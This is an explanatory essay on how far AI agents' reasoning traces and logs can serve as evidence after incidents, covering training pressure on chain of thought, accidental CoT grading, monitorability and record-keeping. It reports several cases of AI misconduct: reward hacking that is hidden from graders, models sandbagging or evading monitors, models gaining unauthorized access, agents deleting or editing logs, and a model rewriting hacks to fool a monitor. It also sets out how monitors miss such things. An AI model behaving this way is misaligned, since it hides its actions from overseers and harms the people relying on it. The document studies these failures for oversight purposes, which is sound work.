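Suppose the shop's agent had spent three days copying customer records to an outside server before it deleted the table. It would have needed to find the records, gain access to them, send them in batches and track which ones it had sent. On the third day, it could have used information from the first day's run only if it received that information as text. *No Global Plan in Chain-of-Thought* (Xu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) also reports signs that models plan only a short way ahead in their activations, which makes a long plan without written steps less likely.

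The plan could be recorded outside the reasoning, such as in a notes file or a message to another agent, so the investigator should search the whole transcript and any files the agent wrote. A long series of harmful actions doesn't prove there was a plan. An agent that takes any access it is offered could cause damage for days by repeating the same easy choice.

| Suspected cause | Could the model handle it without writing it down? | What its absence from a complete raw trace suggests |
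|---|---|---|
| The table's name prompted the deletion | Yes, much like a simple hint | Very little |
| A bias affected the agent's judgement | Yes, even in a task that needs written reasoning | Very little |
| The agent combined two familiar facts | Often, in recent models | Little |
| The agent broke into a server through many dependent steps | Probably not | The agent probably didn't do this |
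| The agent carried out a plan over several days | Probably not, unless each action was an easy choice | There was probably no such plan, if notes and messages contain none either |

The probability calculation from the hint tests shows how much this matters. Suppose other evidence makes it 50% likely that the shop's agent planned to steal the records. Suppose also that such a plan would appear in the trace 95% of the time, and that 1% of traces from incidents without a plan would seem to show one. Among 100 incidents with a plan and 100 without, 5 of the first group and 99 of the second would have traces that mention no plan. A trace with no mention of a plan would therefore lower the probability of one from 50% to 5 in 104, or about 5%. If such a plan would appear only 25% of the time, the probability would fall only to 43%.

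The 95% is an assumption. METR's results make a high rate plausible for a task that the model can't do without written reasoning, but the rate for a real plan could be lower, especially if the model had reason to hide the plan. To justify such a figure, an investigator would have to show that the same model can't carry out similar steps when it has to act immediately, and that it normally writes them down when it can reason first.

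## What does training do to a trace's value as evidence?

Any figure for how often a model writes down its plans applies only to the version that researchers tested. Further training can change what the model writes in its reasoning even if its actions stay the same. This is less of a risk on hard tasks, where the model needs written steps, but models write much of their reasoning out of habit, and training forms those habits. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* argues that training pressure on a trace probably affects a model's tendency to write its thoughts down more than its ability to reason without writing.

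### How training reaches the reasoning

Reasoning models learn largely through reinforcement learning. The model attempts a task many times, and a grader scores each attempt. The grader may be a simple program that tests the model's code, or another language model that reads the transcript. Training then makes the text of high-scoring attempts more likely and the text of low-scoring attempts less likely.

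Training puts direct pressure on the trace if the grader's score depends on the reasoning. Suppose the developer of the shop's agent used a grader that penalized unchecked guesses in the reasoning. The agent could avoid the penalty by checking more often or by no longer writing "probably" when it guessed, and the grader would give both the same score.

Training puts indirect pressure on the trace if the grader sees only the answer or the actions. The same network writes the reasoning and the answer, so a habit it learns for one can spread to the other. Researchers call this spillover. Penalties for long responses can also put indirect pressure on the trace, because a model that has to be brief may drop remarks it doesn't need, such as where an idea came from.

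Developers can also change traces through selection. They might discard training examples whose reasoning looks bad, or train several versions of a model and release the one with the cleanest traces. That version may be the best behaved, or it may only write less about its bad behaviour. Anthropic's April 2026 risk update on Claude Mythos Preview reports a case of filtering training examples. Part of the model's fine-tuning data, the example responses it learned to imitate, came from earlier models' transcripts, and some of the filters Anthropic applied to that data had access to the reasoning.

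### What happens when a grader penalises bad reasoning

The best-known evidence on direct pressure comes from Baker and colleagues (2025), who studied reward hacking. Ezell and colleagues describe an OpenAI agent that planned to cheat in an evaluation by skipping unit tests, the small checks that show whether code works. The plan was evident in the agent's chain of thought, but someone who saw only its actions would have had to infer the plan from the code.

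Baker and colleagues found that heavily penalising models for reasoning about cheating can lead them to hide the cheating instead of giving it up.

Suppose a model earns 1 point for passing a coding test. It can always pass by cheating, but it can solve the problem honestly only 30% of the time. The grader takes off 0.8 points if the model's reasoning mentions cheating.

| What the model does | Average score |
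|---|---|
| Cheats and writes about it | 0.2 |
| Works honestly | 0.3 |
| Cheats without writing about it | 1.0 |

The penalty makes open cheating earn less than honest work, but silent cheating still earns the most. A larger penalty wouldn't change that. The developer would have to fix the test so that cheating fails.

A model trained this way could leave investigators with a misleading trace. If the shop's agent had learned not to write about risks it was ignoring, and it deleted a table it knew might be live, the trace would make it look as if the agent had failed to notice when the table was last changed. The investigator might then recommend the wrong fix.

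OpenAI says its policy is not to directly grade the chain of thought when training reasoning models, because a model rewarded for well-behaved reasoning could learn to leave out incriminating thoughts when it misbehaves.

### What happens when the grader sees only the output

Hiding the reasoning from the grader removes the direct training pressure on it, but training on the final output can still change the reasoning. *Optimizing The Final Output Can Obfuscate CoT (Research Note)*, by lukemarks, jacob_drori and colleagues (2025), includes an experiment in which a model had to work out whether an object would set off a detector. The model reasoned first, then gave an answer with a brief explanation. Penalising the word "detector" only in the explanation also made the model use it less in its reasoning.

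lukemarks and colleagues also gave a model command-line access to a folder with a program that checked its answers. The program contained the correct answer, so the model could cheat by reading the file. Rohin Shah of Google DeepMind praised the research but cautioned that this kind of cheating takes little or no reasoning, and that a model trained on a single task can learn very narrow habits. The experiments show that spillover can happen, but not how much of it to expect in a model trained on thousands of different tasks.

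Training on outcomes can also teach a model to base its decisions on factors that the trace doesn't mention. In *Do models say what they learn?*, researchers used reinforcement learning to teach a 7-billion-parameter model simple biases in loan decisions, such as approving every Canadian applicant. The model learned to decide entirely by attributes such as nationality or gender, but it rarely gave them as factors in its reasoning, even though it had not been penalised for mentioning them.

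Training may also leave phrases in the trace that no longer affect the model's decisions. If the model's early approvals of Canadians happened to mention a steady income, training could make that phrase more common even though income plays no part in the decision. An investigator reading the trace would then find a plausible reason that had no effect on the outcome.

Ordinary training doesn't always make traces less useful. Guan and colleagues tracked monitorability during reinforcement learning runs for two of OpenAI's models and found no material decline on average. However, on some tasks where a hint gave away the answer, the reasoning became shorter and harder to monitor. *Efficient Reasoning Training Does Not Always Harm CoT Faithfulness and Monitorability* found that training models to reason more briefly isn't always harmful either. An average could hide a decline on some tasks, so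 an investigator needs results for the kind of task involved in the incident.

In a Redwood Research article, one researcher suspects that Claude models write out much less of their reasoning than OpenAI's models do, and that indirect pressure explains much of the difference. Claude doesn't separate its reasoning sharply from its answers and sometimes thinks in the answer, so what it learns about answers could easily carry over to its reasoning. This is a guess, and the article includes no measurements of the effect.

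### Accidental grading at Anthropic and OpenAI

In December 2025, Anthropic (2025) added a paragraph to its report on Claude Opus 4.5 to clarify that it still avoided training on the model's chain of thought. It later trained on the chain of thought of several newer models by accident.

According to Anthropic's April update, a technical error gave reward code access to Mythos Preview's reasoning in about 8% of reinforcement learning episodes (individual attempts at a task). The error affected office tasks, computer use through a graphical interface, and a small set of science and engineering problems. The reward code with access sometimes included preference models, which score responses by how much people would probably like them. The error also affected Claude Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6.

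Redwood Research reports that an earlier error of this kind affected less than 0.01% of Opus 4.6's samples, mostly near the end of training. Graders could also see Claude Opus 4's reasoning, apparently because Anthropic hadn't decided whether to prevent this.

Anthropic published new estimates in August 2026. *Anthropic Risk Report* (Zvi, 2026), a commentary on the company's report, quotes them and calls them lower bounds. The table adds OpenAI's figure for GPT-5.4 Thinking.

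| Model | Share of training episodes in which a grader could see the reasoning |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.2% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 5.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 1.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.27% |
| Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | 2.7% |
| GPT-5.4 Thinking | 1.5% |

The August estimates count only episodes that Anthropic trained on, which may explain why Mythos Preview's share is below the 8% from April. Anthropic also said it had believed it had removed almost all the leaks, but then found more.

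The PocketOS agent ran on Opus 4.6, so graders could see the reasoning in roughly one in 500 of the model's training episodes. An investigator would still need to know what those graders rewarded. The reasoning might not have affected scores from a program that only checked whether a number was correct, but a preference model might have given higher scores to traces that sounded careful.

OpenAI searched earlier training runs with a new automated system and found that graders had seen the reasoning by mistake in some runs for GPT-5.4 Thinking, the Instant models from GPT-5.1 to GPT-5.4, GPT-5.3 mini and GPT-5.4 mini, but not for GPT-5.5. On May 8, OpenAI (2026) announced that it was improving its real-time detection of such errors, its safeguards and its internal checks.

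The two companies reported different effects. OpenAI found no clear reduction in monitorability but couldn't rule out effects that are harder to measure. Anthropic was at first unsure how much the error had affected Mythos Preview. By August, according to Zvi, it believed the exposure had substantially damaged the model's monitorability. The evidence came from SHADE-Arena, a test in which a model tries to complete a secret side task without being caught. Anthropic saw no sign that the model's reasoning had become less faithful.

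These results don't show that 5% is harmful and 1.5% is safe, because the companies used different graders, tasks and tests, and the models differ in many other ways.

### What OpenAI's checks could have missed

OpenAI gave Redwood Research an early draft of its findings. Redwood's reviewer mostly agrees with OpenAI in *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* and says the evidence removed about 80% of the extra concern the accident had raised.

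In its two main checks, OpenAI found no easily measured difference between the scores from graders that saw the reasoning and those from graders that didn't, and found that the models' monitorability scores stayed fairly constant during the affected training. It also repeated the training for GPT-5.4 Instant and saw no effect on the score, but it didn't do this for GPT-5.4 Thinking.

A rare but important change could pass both checks. Redwood Research imagines a model that mentions a goal of gaining power in 0.1% of the affected episodes. The grader marks it down only in those episodes, and the model learns to stop mentioning the goal. The average scores would barely change. The reviewer considers this kind of suppression plausible but unlikely, with a probability of perhaps 3%.

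A small share can also be a large amount of training. The review supposes that GPT-5.4 Thinking's training run might have covered ten trillion tokens. If graders saw the reasoning in 1.5% of it, and seeing the reasoning changed the score in 1% of those cases, then

10,000,000,000,000 × 0.015 × 0.01 = 1,500,000,000

tokens would have come under pressure. Redwood points out that this could exceed the training in most of the published experiments on how quickly reasoning becomes harder to monitor. OpenAI keeps the real amount secret for commercial reasons.

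OpenAI's best reply is further experiments in which it deliberately let graders see the reasoning. All but one exposed more samples to graders than the accidents had in any released model, and OpenAI found no substantial change in the properties it measured. Redwood finds this convincing for those properties, which included how confident the reasoning sounded. But a model might learn to drop rare remarks about its goals much sooner than it changes its general tone.

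In Redwood's example, the model's reasoning would probably still reveal an attempt to do damage, even if it no longer mentioned the goal behind it. An investigator could then use the trace to establish what the agent was trying to do, but would learn little from it about why.

Removing an error from the next training run also doesn't guarantee that the new model will be free of its effects. OpenAI sometimes trains new models on the outputs of older ones, and Redwood warns that the new models may inherit reasoning habits that came from flawed training. GPT-5.5 was not itself subject to the accidental grading, but it could still have inherited its effects.

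### Why GPT-6 Astra's silences deserve less weight

OpenAI's *Safety overview*, published on September 3, 2026, with the company's newest flagship model, GPT-6 Astra, reports that Astra is less monitorable than GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra is less likely to include incriminating information in its reasoning and better at controlling what it writes there.

The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model* quotes a more detailed document in which OpenAI calls the decrease in monitorability "substantial" and reports it across most output lengths. The monitors in the comparison had the full context, which suggests that the rest of the transcript didn't make up for what was missing from the reasoning.

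*Astra is hard to monitor* quotes OpenAI's description of two kinds of test. Some did not try to influence how Astra behaved towards the monitor, while others tried to make it evade monitoring. In the second kind, Astra could deliberately underperform in evaluations without being detected, and it sometimes evaded OpenAI's internal monitors when asked to carry out sabotage.

OpenAI stresses that its findings on evasion come largely from tests in which it told the model to evade the monitor. It also says Astra breaks safety and security restrictions less often than GPT-5.6 Sol. It found no evidence that Astra hides a code in ordinary-looking reasoning, and concludes that the risk may be largely limited to tasks that need little reasoning. That conclusion fits the necessity argument, but many agent accidents begin with such tasks.

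The increase in control seems to be recent. OpenAI had earlier found that models struggled to shape their reasoning on request and that further training after the initial stage made them worse at it. Forkast, a trade publication, reports that the score for this ability rose from 16.1% in GPT-5.6 Sol to 60.9% in Astra. A high score makes it more plausible that a model shapes its reasoning when nobody has asked it to, but doesn't show that it does.

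The safety overview doesn't explain why monitorability fell. Training is one possible cause, since OpenAI changed its grading during reinforcement learning as part of its work on Astra's behaviour. The model's design is another. Fortune (2026) reported that Astra uses looped transformers, which pass information through the same layers repeatedly before producing the next token and so allow more steps without text. The safety experts it interviewed worried mainly that other companies would take the technique further, and did not claim that it necessarily made Astra's own reasoning harder to monitor.

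An investigator can use the result without knowing its cause. Because Astra is less monitorable than GPT-5.6 Sol, the absence of a harmful motive from Astra's trace is weaker evidence that the model had none than the same absence would be in Sol's trace. Lower monitorability is no reason to dismiss a harmful motive that does appear in Astra's trace.

### How pressure changes the weight of a mention or a silence

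Penalizing incriminating reasoning makes a trace less useful as evidence by lowering the mention rate. A reward for reassuring reasoning also damages the trace, but it does so by raising the false-mention rate, because the model learns to give the approved reason whether or not that reason influenced its behavior.

The next table uses the probability formulas from the hint tests to show the difference. The rates are illustrative, and each row starts from a 50% probability that the suspected factor caused the action.

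| Training history | Mention rate | False-mention rate | Probability after an omission | Probability after a mention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No known pressure | 90% | 1% | 9% | 99% |
| Penalty for mentioning the factor | 45% | 1% | 36% | 98% |
| Reward for mentioning the factor | 90% | 40% | 14% | 69% |

In the second row, the factor might be a wish to finish the task despite the risk. The penalty has made the omission of that wish from the trace much less informative, but an admission of it is still almost conclusive. In the third row, the factor might be a belief that the table was test data. If the model gives that reason in 40% of the cases where it played no part, finding it in the trace is much weaker evidence that it affected the model's action.

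The same sentence can therefore deserve different weight in two models' traces. This resembles the reasoning about motive in *Palmer v. Hoffman*, but the source of the bias is in the developer's records rather than in the circumstances of the accident.

Anthropic has assessed four incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorized access to real companies' systems during cybersecurity evaluations. In one of them, Mythos 5 repeatedly stated in its reasoning that it was in a simulation, despite clear evidence that it wasn't. The statement counts in the model's favor, since attacking a simulated target would have been part of its task. But graders could see the reasoning in 2.7% of the model's training episodes. Before giving the statement much weight, an investigator should find out whether those graders rewarded similar remarks, and how often the model makes them when it has no reason to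 believe them.

Models may also think about tests without writing about them. OpenAI found that reasoning about feedback and oversight, which it calls metagaming, increased during training, and warned that this reasoning may not stay visible in the trace. *Claude Mythos knows when it's breaking the rules*, an article on the AI news site Transformer, reports that Anthropic found signs, using tools that read activations, that Mythos Preview suspected a test in about 29% of transcripts without writing about it. These findings don't show that accidental grading was the cause. But if a Mythos Preview trace doesn't mention a test, an investigator can't conclude that the model believed the situation was real.

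Training gives investigators another reason to trust a model's later explanation less than its trace. Developers may try not to grade the reasoning, but they routinely grade answers, and an explanation to a user counts as one. After testing Mythos Preview internally, Anthropic added training episodes in which the transcript already contained misconduct, and taught the model to admit what had gone wrong. This may well make models more honest about their mistakes. But a confession from such a model is then partly a trained response to signs of misconduct, and the model may give it without any record of why it acted as it did.

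### What to ask the developer

Investigators can't tell from a trace what training pressure shaped it, so they have to ask the developer. General assurances aren't enough, because Anthropic's systems sometimes exposed the reasoning to training even while its practice was not to train on it. The table lists the facts to request and how each answer could change the trace's value as evidence.

| Fact to request | Effect on a mention | Effect on a silence |
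|---|---|---|
| The exact model version, including any changes after release | Results for another version give only a rough guide | The same |
| Whether any grader saw the reasoning, in what share and number of episodes, on which tasks and at what stage | Discount reasons that the grader rewarded; an admission it penalised stays strong | Give little weight to the absence of anything it penalised |
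| Whether changing only the reasoning changed the score | No change makes a trained-in reason less likely | A small change leaves room for the loss of rare remarks |
| What the graders penalised in answers and actions | Watch for approved phrases that have spread to the reasoning | Discount silence about the same subject |
| Any penalty for length | Little change | Discount the absence of side remarks, such as the source of an idea |
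| Whether filters on the training examples read the reasoning, and which earlier models wrote the examples | Reassuring reasons may be imitations | Earlier models' omissions may have carried over |
| Monitorability results for similar tasks, before and after the relevant training | A low false-mention rate supports the stated reason | A high mention rate gives a silence real weight |
| Corrections made after earlier incidents | Check whether the stated reason was part of the correction | Check whether the correction penalised the missing words |

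If the developer reports none of these pressures, investigators can rely more on the mention rates from tests of that model. If the developer doesn't know or refuses to answer, investigators should treat reassuring statements and omissions in the trace cautiously but still follow up any incriminating statement.

Some of these answers are easy to test. Redwood Research suggests changing only the reasoning in a sample of episodes and checking whether the score changes. It also estimates that inspecting 100 random grader inputs would probably have revealed the error that affected 8% of Mythos Preview's episodes. The chance of missing an error that common is 0.92¹⁰⁰, or about 1 in 4,000. But for an error that affects 0.2% of episodes, as in Opus 4.6, the chance is 0.998¹⁰⁰, or about 82%, and a 95% chance of finding at least one affected episode would require around 1,500 samples. Before accepting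 that there was no exposure, an investigator should ask how the developer checked for it and in how many episodes.

Investigators can also request new measurements. OpenAI has released some of its monitorability tests and the code for its score, though it withheld tests that rely on private data. Someone with access to the model's raw reasoning could run the released tests on the version involved in the incident. A good result would support using the trace in general, but the tests could miss the kind of rare omission that Redwood describes.

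### Whether correcting a model spoils its later traces

An investigation can itself prompt training that makes later traces less useful as evidence. Suppose investigators publish the shop's trace and cite the words "probably a copy, not certain" as the point where the agent should have stopped. If the developer then penalises expressions of doubt before a deletion, the agent may learn to delete tables without expressing any.

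The shop could instead remove the agent's permission to delete live tables, which wouldn't change the model. Or the developer could build training tasks in which deleting an unchecked table lowers the score, whatever the reasoning contains. That training would put pressure on the trace only indirectly, through spillover from training the model's actions.

Anthropic describes a similar approach for Mythos Preview. Its staff act on problems that their monitors detect, but they don't use the monitors' verdicts as a training reward. For subtler problems, they look for the underlying cause, then recreate the problem in a simple test and develop the correction on different data. They keep the original monitoring out of this process so that it can still serve as an independent check.

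Anthropic used new training tasks to discourage Mythos Preview from gaining extra access and taking destructive shortcuts. The tasks rewarded the model for avoiding these behaviours but not for finishing the work, so it had nothing to gain by doing them secretly, unlike in the coding example, where silent cheating was rewarded.

Some pressure remains even with these precautions. If a developer keeps adjusting a model until the monitors stop finding problems, it's selecting for models that don't trigger the monitors, whether or not it trains on their verdicts. Another Anthropic experiment suggests how repeated feedback can help bad behaviour escape notice. Researchers had Mythos Preview rewrite transcripts of reward hacking that their training monitor reliably detected, to make the hacking less noticeable. After one attempt, the monitor still rated all of the hacks as severe problems. When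 the model could read the monitor's reasoning and make up to 50 edits over ten rounds, the monitor no longer rated about 40% of the tested hacks as severe.

Anthropic considers the repeated version unrealistically hostile, because it doesn't train its models against this monitor. The experiment also doesn't measure what training would do to the model's own reasoning, because the model was editing finished transcripts. Still, the results suggest that one careful correction is much less risky for later traces than repeatedly correcting whatever the monitor last found.

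Developers can check whether a correction has damaged the trace's value as evidence by running the same hint tests and monitorability tests before and after it. They should keep a copy of the earlier model. If the corrected model takes the same risks but mentions them less often, the correction has changed the trace but not the behaviour.

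## Is the log complete, unaltered and readable, and who may see it?

Testing a model's traces and closely reading the trace from a single incident both require the raw text, but usually only the model's developer can read it. Outsiders rely on what the developer and the business running the agent give them.

### Who holds which record

| Party | What it normally has | What it normally lacks |
|---|---|---|
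| Model developer | The ability to read the raw trace, though perhaps no stored copy | The business's server logs and settings |
| Business running the agent | Instructions, tool calls, tool outputs and messages, perhaps with a summary or encrypted copy of the reasoning | The raw trace, unless it uses a model that returns it |
| User | The conversation and whatever else the app displays | Most of the log |
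| Outside investigator | Whatever the developer and the business provide | A way to read encrypted reasoning without the developer |
| Public | News reports, company statements and screenshots | Nearly all of the log |

OpenAI supplies a summary only if the business's software asks for one, and may first require the business to verify its organization. Google's *Gemini thinking* describes a similar system, in which summaries are off by default and every reasoning step has an encrypted signature representing the model's reasoning.

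When thinking is on, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and older models return a summary of it by default, while newer models return an empty field. A business that moved its agent from Opus 4.6 to Opus 5.5 without changing the default setting would stop collecting summaries and might not notice until after an accident.

McCanna, in *the text in claude codes extended thinking*, describes opening session logs saved by Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, and finding a 600-character signature but no reasoning text. McCanna warns businesses to check this before they promise anyone an audit trail, and adds that customers needed an enterprise agreement to get the full text. An investigator should therefore ask whether the business had such an agreement.

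The companies give several reasons for withholding raw traces. OpenAI cites safety in *Better performance from reasoning models using the Responses API*, a guide from the time of its o3 and o4-mini models, and Anthropic says its summaries prevent misuse. *Stealing Reasoning Traces from Proprietary LLM APIs* (Panfilov, Schmotz and colleagues, 2026) adds that developers want to protect their intellectual property, since competitors could train models on the text.

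Some developers return the raw trace. *When the Chain Breaks* (2026) lists DeepSeek, Qwen and Mistral among them as of March 2026. A business can also run an open-weight model on its own computers. OpenAI's *How to handle the raw chain of thought in gpt-oss* explains that its gpt-oss models write their reasoning to a separate channel, which the business can save. A business that expects to need raw traces can therefore choose a model that makes them available.

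An investigator who doesn't have the text of the reasoning can often still find out how much there was. OpenAI and Google report the number of reasoning tokens with each response, because customers pay for them. If the shop's records show 4,000 reasoning tokens before the deletion and the summary is three sentences long, most of the reasoning is missing. If they show none, the model didn't produce a separate trace for that step.

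### How summaries differ from raw traces

Researchers have published little about what summaries leave out. Li and colleagues describe how summaries might mislead a reader, but they used only raw traces and internal activations in their experiments and left the comparison with summaries to future work.

In the closest work to a direct comparison, Panfilov and colleagues recovered hidden reasoning from models made by OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and found it more detailed than the companies' own summaries. They couldn't guarantee that the recovered text matched the original word for word, although its length was usually close to the number of tokens the companies reported. This supports the view that summaries omit detail, but it doesn't show how often they omit detail an investigator needs.

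The value of a summary also depends on its reader. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026) cites an evaluation by Algaba and colleagues, who measured how much summaries and traces helped a reader predict whether a model's answer was correct. The benefit depended substantially on how capable the reader was and whether they could also see the prompt. An investigator who has the complete tool calls and instructions may therefore gain less from a summary than someone who has only the final message.

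Anthropic says that on Claude Opus 4.6 and earlier models, the first few lines of summarized thinking output are more verbose than the rest. An agent often restates its task at the start and settles on an action near the end, so the extra detail may be where it is least useful.

An investigator who has only a summary should give an omission even less weight than in a raw trace, because the summarizer may have dropped something the model wrote. A reason stated in the summary is somewhat stronger evidence, but the investigator should attribute it to the summary and not quote it as the model's own words.

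### What an encrypted copy can prove

A business should keep its copy of the encrypted reasoning, even though it can't read it, because there may not be another copy. Panfilov and colleagues explain that developers send the encrypted text to customers partly to avoid storing it themselves.

The encrypted block also includes a code that lets the developer detect tampering, so the shop couldn't rewrite the agent's reasoning without making the block invalid. Few ordinary log files have that protection.

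But a valid block shows only that the developer's system produced it, not necessarily where it belongs in the record. In tests up to July 2026, Panfilov and colleagues found that the companies' systems accepted blocks out of order or from other sessions. Several newer Claude models, and OpenAI's models from GPT-6.2 onward, now check whether the text before a block has changed. For older models, an investigator needs other evidence to place the block, such as timestamps or a tool result that the decrypted text mentions.

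The business should also keep its account open. Anthropic says that reasoning from some of its newest models, including Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Fable 5.2, works only in the account that produced it or a linked one.

Encrypted reasoning creates a privacy problem when a business shares its logs. Panfilov and colleagues found 367 items of personal information and 182 credentials, such as passwords and access keys, in encrypted blocks that developers had posted publicly. The developers couldn't remove these secrets because they couldn't read the blocks. An investigator should therefore receive such a log in confidence, and the developer should check the decrypted text before anyone publishes it.

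### Ordinary ways a record fails

Records often have unintended gaps. *Externalization in LLM Agents* (2026), a review of agent software, describes good logging as normally covering every model call, tool call, memory read or write, and decision branch, and linking each action to what led to it. An investigator can check a record against this list for missing parts.

APIs sometimes fail to return reasoning summaries. In *O3 model in API often omits reasoning summary despite reasoning.summary*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, someone who appears to be OpenAI staff calls this behaviour "known and expected", particularly when the request includes tools. Agents nearly always use tools, so the problem affects the runs investigators care about most. Developers have reported similar gaps elsewhere, including JD42 in *'concise' reasoning summary returns null since March 27* and a Google user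 in *Missing Gemini thought summaries*. These are individual complaints and don't show how common the problem is.

Google says a summary can also be empty because the request was simple or the reasoning contained images. An empty field could mean that the model reasoned very little, the business had turned summaries off, or something went wrong.

The business's own software can also lose reasoning. Anthropic sometimes withholds part of a trace for safety reasons and returns it as a separate type of encrypted block. Software that saves only ordinary thinking blocks will drop these without an error message. OpenAI tells developers using gpt-oss to remove earlier reasoning from the model's input once it has given its final answer. This suits the model, but a business that logs only the current input will lose the trace.

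OpenAI warns that a model may reach its token limit while it's still reasoning, before it produces any visible output. If a log shows reasoning but no action, an investigator should check whether the response was incomplete before concluding that the agent's plan changed.

*Soei* (2026) reports, from a review of tools that track coding agents, that monitoring tools can overwrite one another's records, and gives an overwritten to-do list as an example. If the shop's agent began with "check which tables are live" on its list, and a later list without that item replaced the first, the investigator would see the final plan but not the one the agent abandoned.

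If timestamps are lost, an investigator cannot match the agent's log with the database server's. Even with timestamps, if the two computers' clocks disagree by a few minutes, a programmer's change to the table may appear to come after the deletion when it came before.

Businesses also delete logs to save space or protect privacy. OpenAI keeps stored responses for 30 days by default, which may be too short if a customer discovers the damage months later. *Reasoning Provenance for Autonomous AI Agents* (Vispute and Kadam, 2026) describes an agent recorder that deletes records after 14 days by default and keeps only the latest 50, unless someone marks one for preservation. An agent that handled 200 jobs a day would reach the 50-record limit in six hours.

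The most serious weakness is a log that the agent can change. The shop's agent had instructions to free disk space, so it might have deleted its own log files for that reason alone. An agent could also edit its log files to conceal something. Investigators had to deal with altered and missing records after OpenAI's agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026. If the agent had permission to write to the log, the investigator should look for a copy that the agent couldn't reach.

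### Comparing an agent's account with an independent record

Vispute and Kadam, two engineers at Oracle, propose keeping two records of every run. The agent writes one, stating at each step what it intends to do, what it concluded from the result and how that changes its plan. Separate software writes the other, recording what the agent actually did.

This software works at three points. It saves each request to an outside tool along with the response, logs each command the agent runs, and watches for files that the agent creates, changes or deletes. The agent can read these logs but can't modify them. After the run, another program compares the two records and checks three things:

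- whether each action appears in both records
- whether the agent named the tool it actually used
- whether the agent reported the inputs it actually sent

It then gives the agent's account a fidelity score from 0 to 1. The agent may have fabricated an action that appears only in its account, or hidden one that appears only in the independent record. The account can also misstate an action's input. Vispute and Kadam describe an agent that reports a search in the Montreal region when its request specified Ashburn.

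In the shop's case, the independent record could expose a false claim that the agent had checked whether the table was in use.

The comparison can't show whether the agent gave its real reason. Vispute and Kadam illustrate this with two runs of an agent that diagnoses database faults. In both, the agent checks the same network component with identical tool calls, but in one it's working through every layer in turn, while in the other it's responding to a clue in an error message. Vispute and Kadam acknowledge that the stated intentions come from the agent and may be rationalizations.

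The agent writes these statements for a reader because its instructions ask for them, much like Claude's progress updates, so they aren't a raw trace either. Vispute and Kadam say that asking for such notes often improves the model's responses. If so, writing the notes may also change what the agent does, just as people in the think-aloud experiments performed differently when they explained their thinking.

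The separate software also can't record everything an agent does. If an agent runs a program it has written, the log will show the command that started the program but not necessarily everything the program did. The investigator would still need records from the systems the program touched, such as the database server.

Very little of the proposal has published test results behind it:

| Part of the proposal | Evidence so far |
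|---|---|
| Software for recording the agent's account | Vispute and Kadam describe a working version and an early deployment with a fault-finding agent |
| Storage | An estimate of 25 to 130 KB for an invented ten-step run, against about 560 KB for a common alternative |
| Comparison with the independent record | A design and an example, but no fidelity scores |
| Accuracy of stated intentions | A plan for experts to rate 50 randomly chosen steps |

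Without fidelity scores, nobody can tell how often the comparison would catch a false report or raise a false alarm. But investigators already apply the same principle without this software when they compare an agent's statements with a hosting company's records, as in the PocketOS case.

### Traces that are hard to read

A complete raw trace can still be hard to understand. Suppose the shop's trace read "orders_copy big, prob, rm". "Rm" is a common command for deleting files, but "prob" could mean "probably a copy" or "problem", so investigators might not be able to tell whether the agent was guessing or saw the danger.

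*DeepSeek-R1* (2025) reports that the traces of an early version of the model, R1-Zero, were hard to read and mixed languages. R1-Zero had learned to reason through reinforcement learning alone. For R1, the researchers added a reward for keeping to one language, which made the traces easier to read but slightly reduced the model's performance. The reward also put direct training pressure on the trace, though on its language rather than on the reasons in it.

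Familiar words used in unusual ways can be hard to notice. In *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training*, Schoen, Nitishinskaya and colleagues (2025) found that OpenAI's o3 used words such as "disclaim", "overshadow" and "illusions" this way. An investigator can look up how the same model uses such a word in other runs, where the model's later actions may make the meaning clearer.

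Jose (2025) studied 14 reasoning models in *Reasoning Models Sometimes Output Illegible Chains of Thought*. Apart from Claude, the models trained to reason through reinforcement learning often produced reasoning that neither people nor other models could follow, then gave a readable answer. When Jose forced a model to rely only on the readable parts of its reasoning, its accuracy fell by 53%, which suggests that the unreadable parts were useful. But across repeated attempts, less readable reasoning was no more likely to lead to a correct answer, so the role of the unreadable parts remains uncertain.

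Jose also found that traces became less readable on harder questions. This limits the necessity argument, because a model that must write down its steps to solve a hard task may still write them unclearly.

Readers can also misjudge reasoning written in plain English. In the security experiment by Li and colleagues, the jury of language models identified only 4 of 34 incorrect analyses. It unanimously accepted one that was wrong about how a computer finds the end of a piece of text. Two people who judged one model's analyses agreed only moderately. For a technical incident, at least two people who know the system should therefore read the trace separately. Anyone who translates it or expands its abbreviations should keep the original beside the new version.

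### What the law requires

The main logging duties in the European Union's AI Act apply to high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants or assess people's credit. The shop's agent probably wouldn't count as high-risk. The other rules here cover developers of the most capable models and mainly address severe harm.

| Rule | Who must act | What they must do | Start date |
|---|---|---|---|
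| AI Act, Article 12 | Providers of high-risk systems | Build systems that can record events automatically | December 2, 2027, or August 2, 2028, depending on the system |
| AI Act, Article 19 | Providers of high-risk systems | Keep the logs they control for at least six months | The same |
| AI Act, Article 26 | Organizations using high-risk systems | Keep the logs they control for at least six months | The same |
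| AI Act, Article 73 | Providers of high-risk systems | Report serious incidents within 15 days, or sooner in the gravest cases | In practice, the same |
| EU code of practice for general-purpose AI | Developers of the most capable models that sign it | Report serious incidents within 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm, and keep the documentation for at least five years | August 2, 2025 |
| California's SB 53 | Developers of frontier models | Report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or 24 hours if they pose an imminent risk of death or serious injury | January 1, 2026 |
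| New York's RAISE Act | Large developers of frontier models | Report safety incidents within 72 hours | January 1, 2027 |

None of these logging or reporting rules mentions reasoning traces. Article 12 requires records of events that help people identify risks and monitor the system. A tool call is clearly an event, but a company could argue that the reasoning before it isn't. A company also has to keep only those logs that are under its control, and the articles don't explain how this applies to an encrypted trace that it holds but can't read.

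The EU code mentions transparency into chain-of-thought reasoning as a possible safety measure. Under the code, an incident report must analyse the root cause and describe the model outputs that led to the incident. A developer might well need the reasoning trace to do this, but the code doesn't require the developer to hand it over.

California's law covers some cases in which a model deceives its developer to get around controls. The reasoning trace could be the main evidence of such deception, but the law requires only a short, plain description of the incident.

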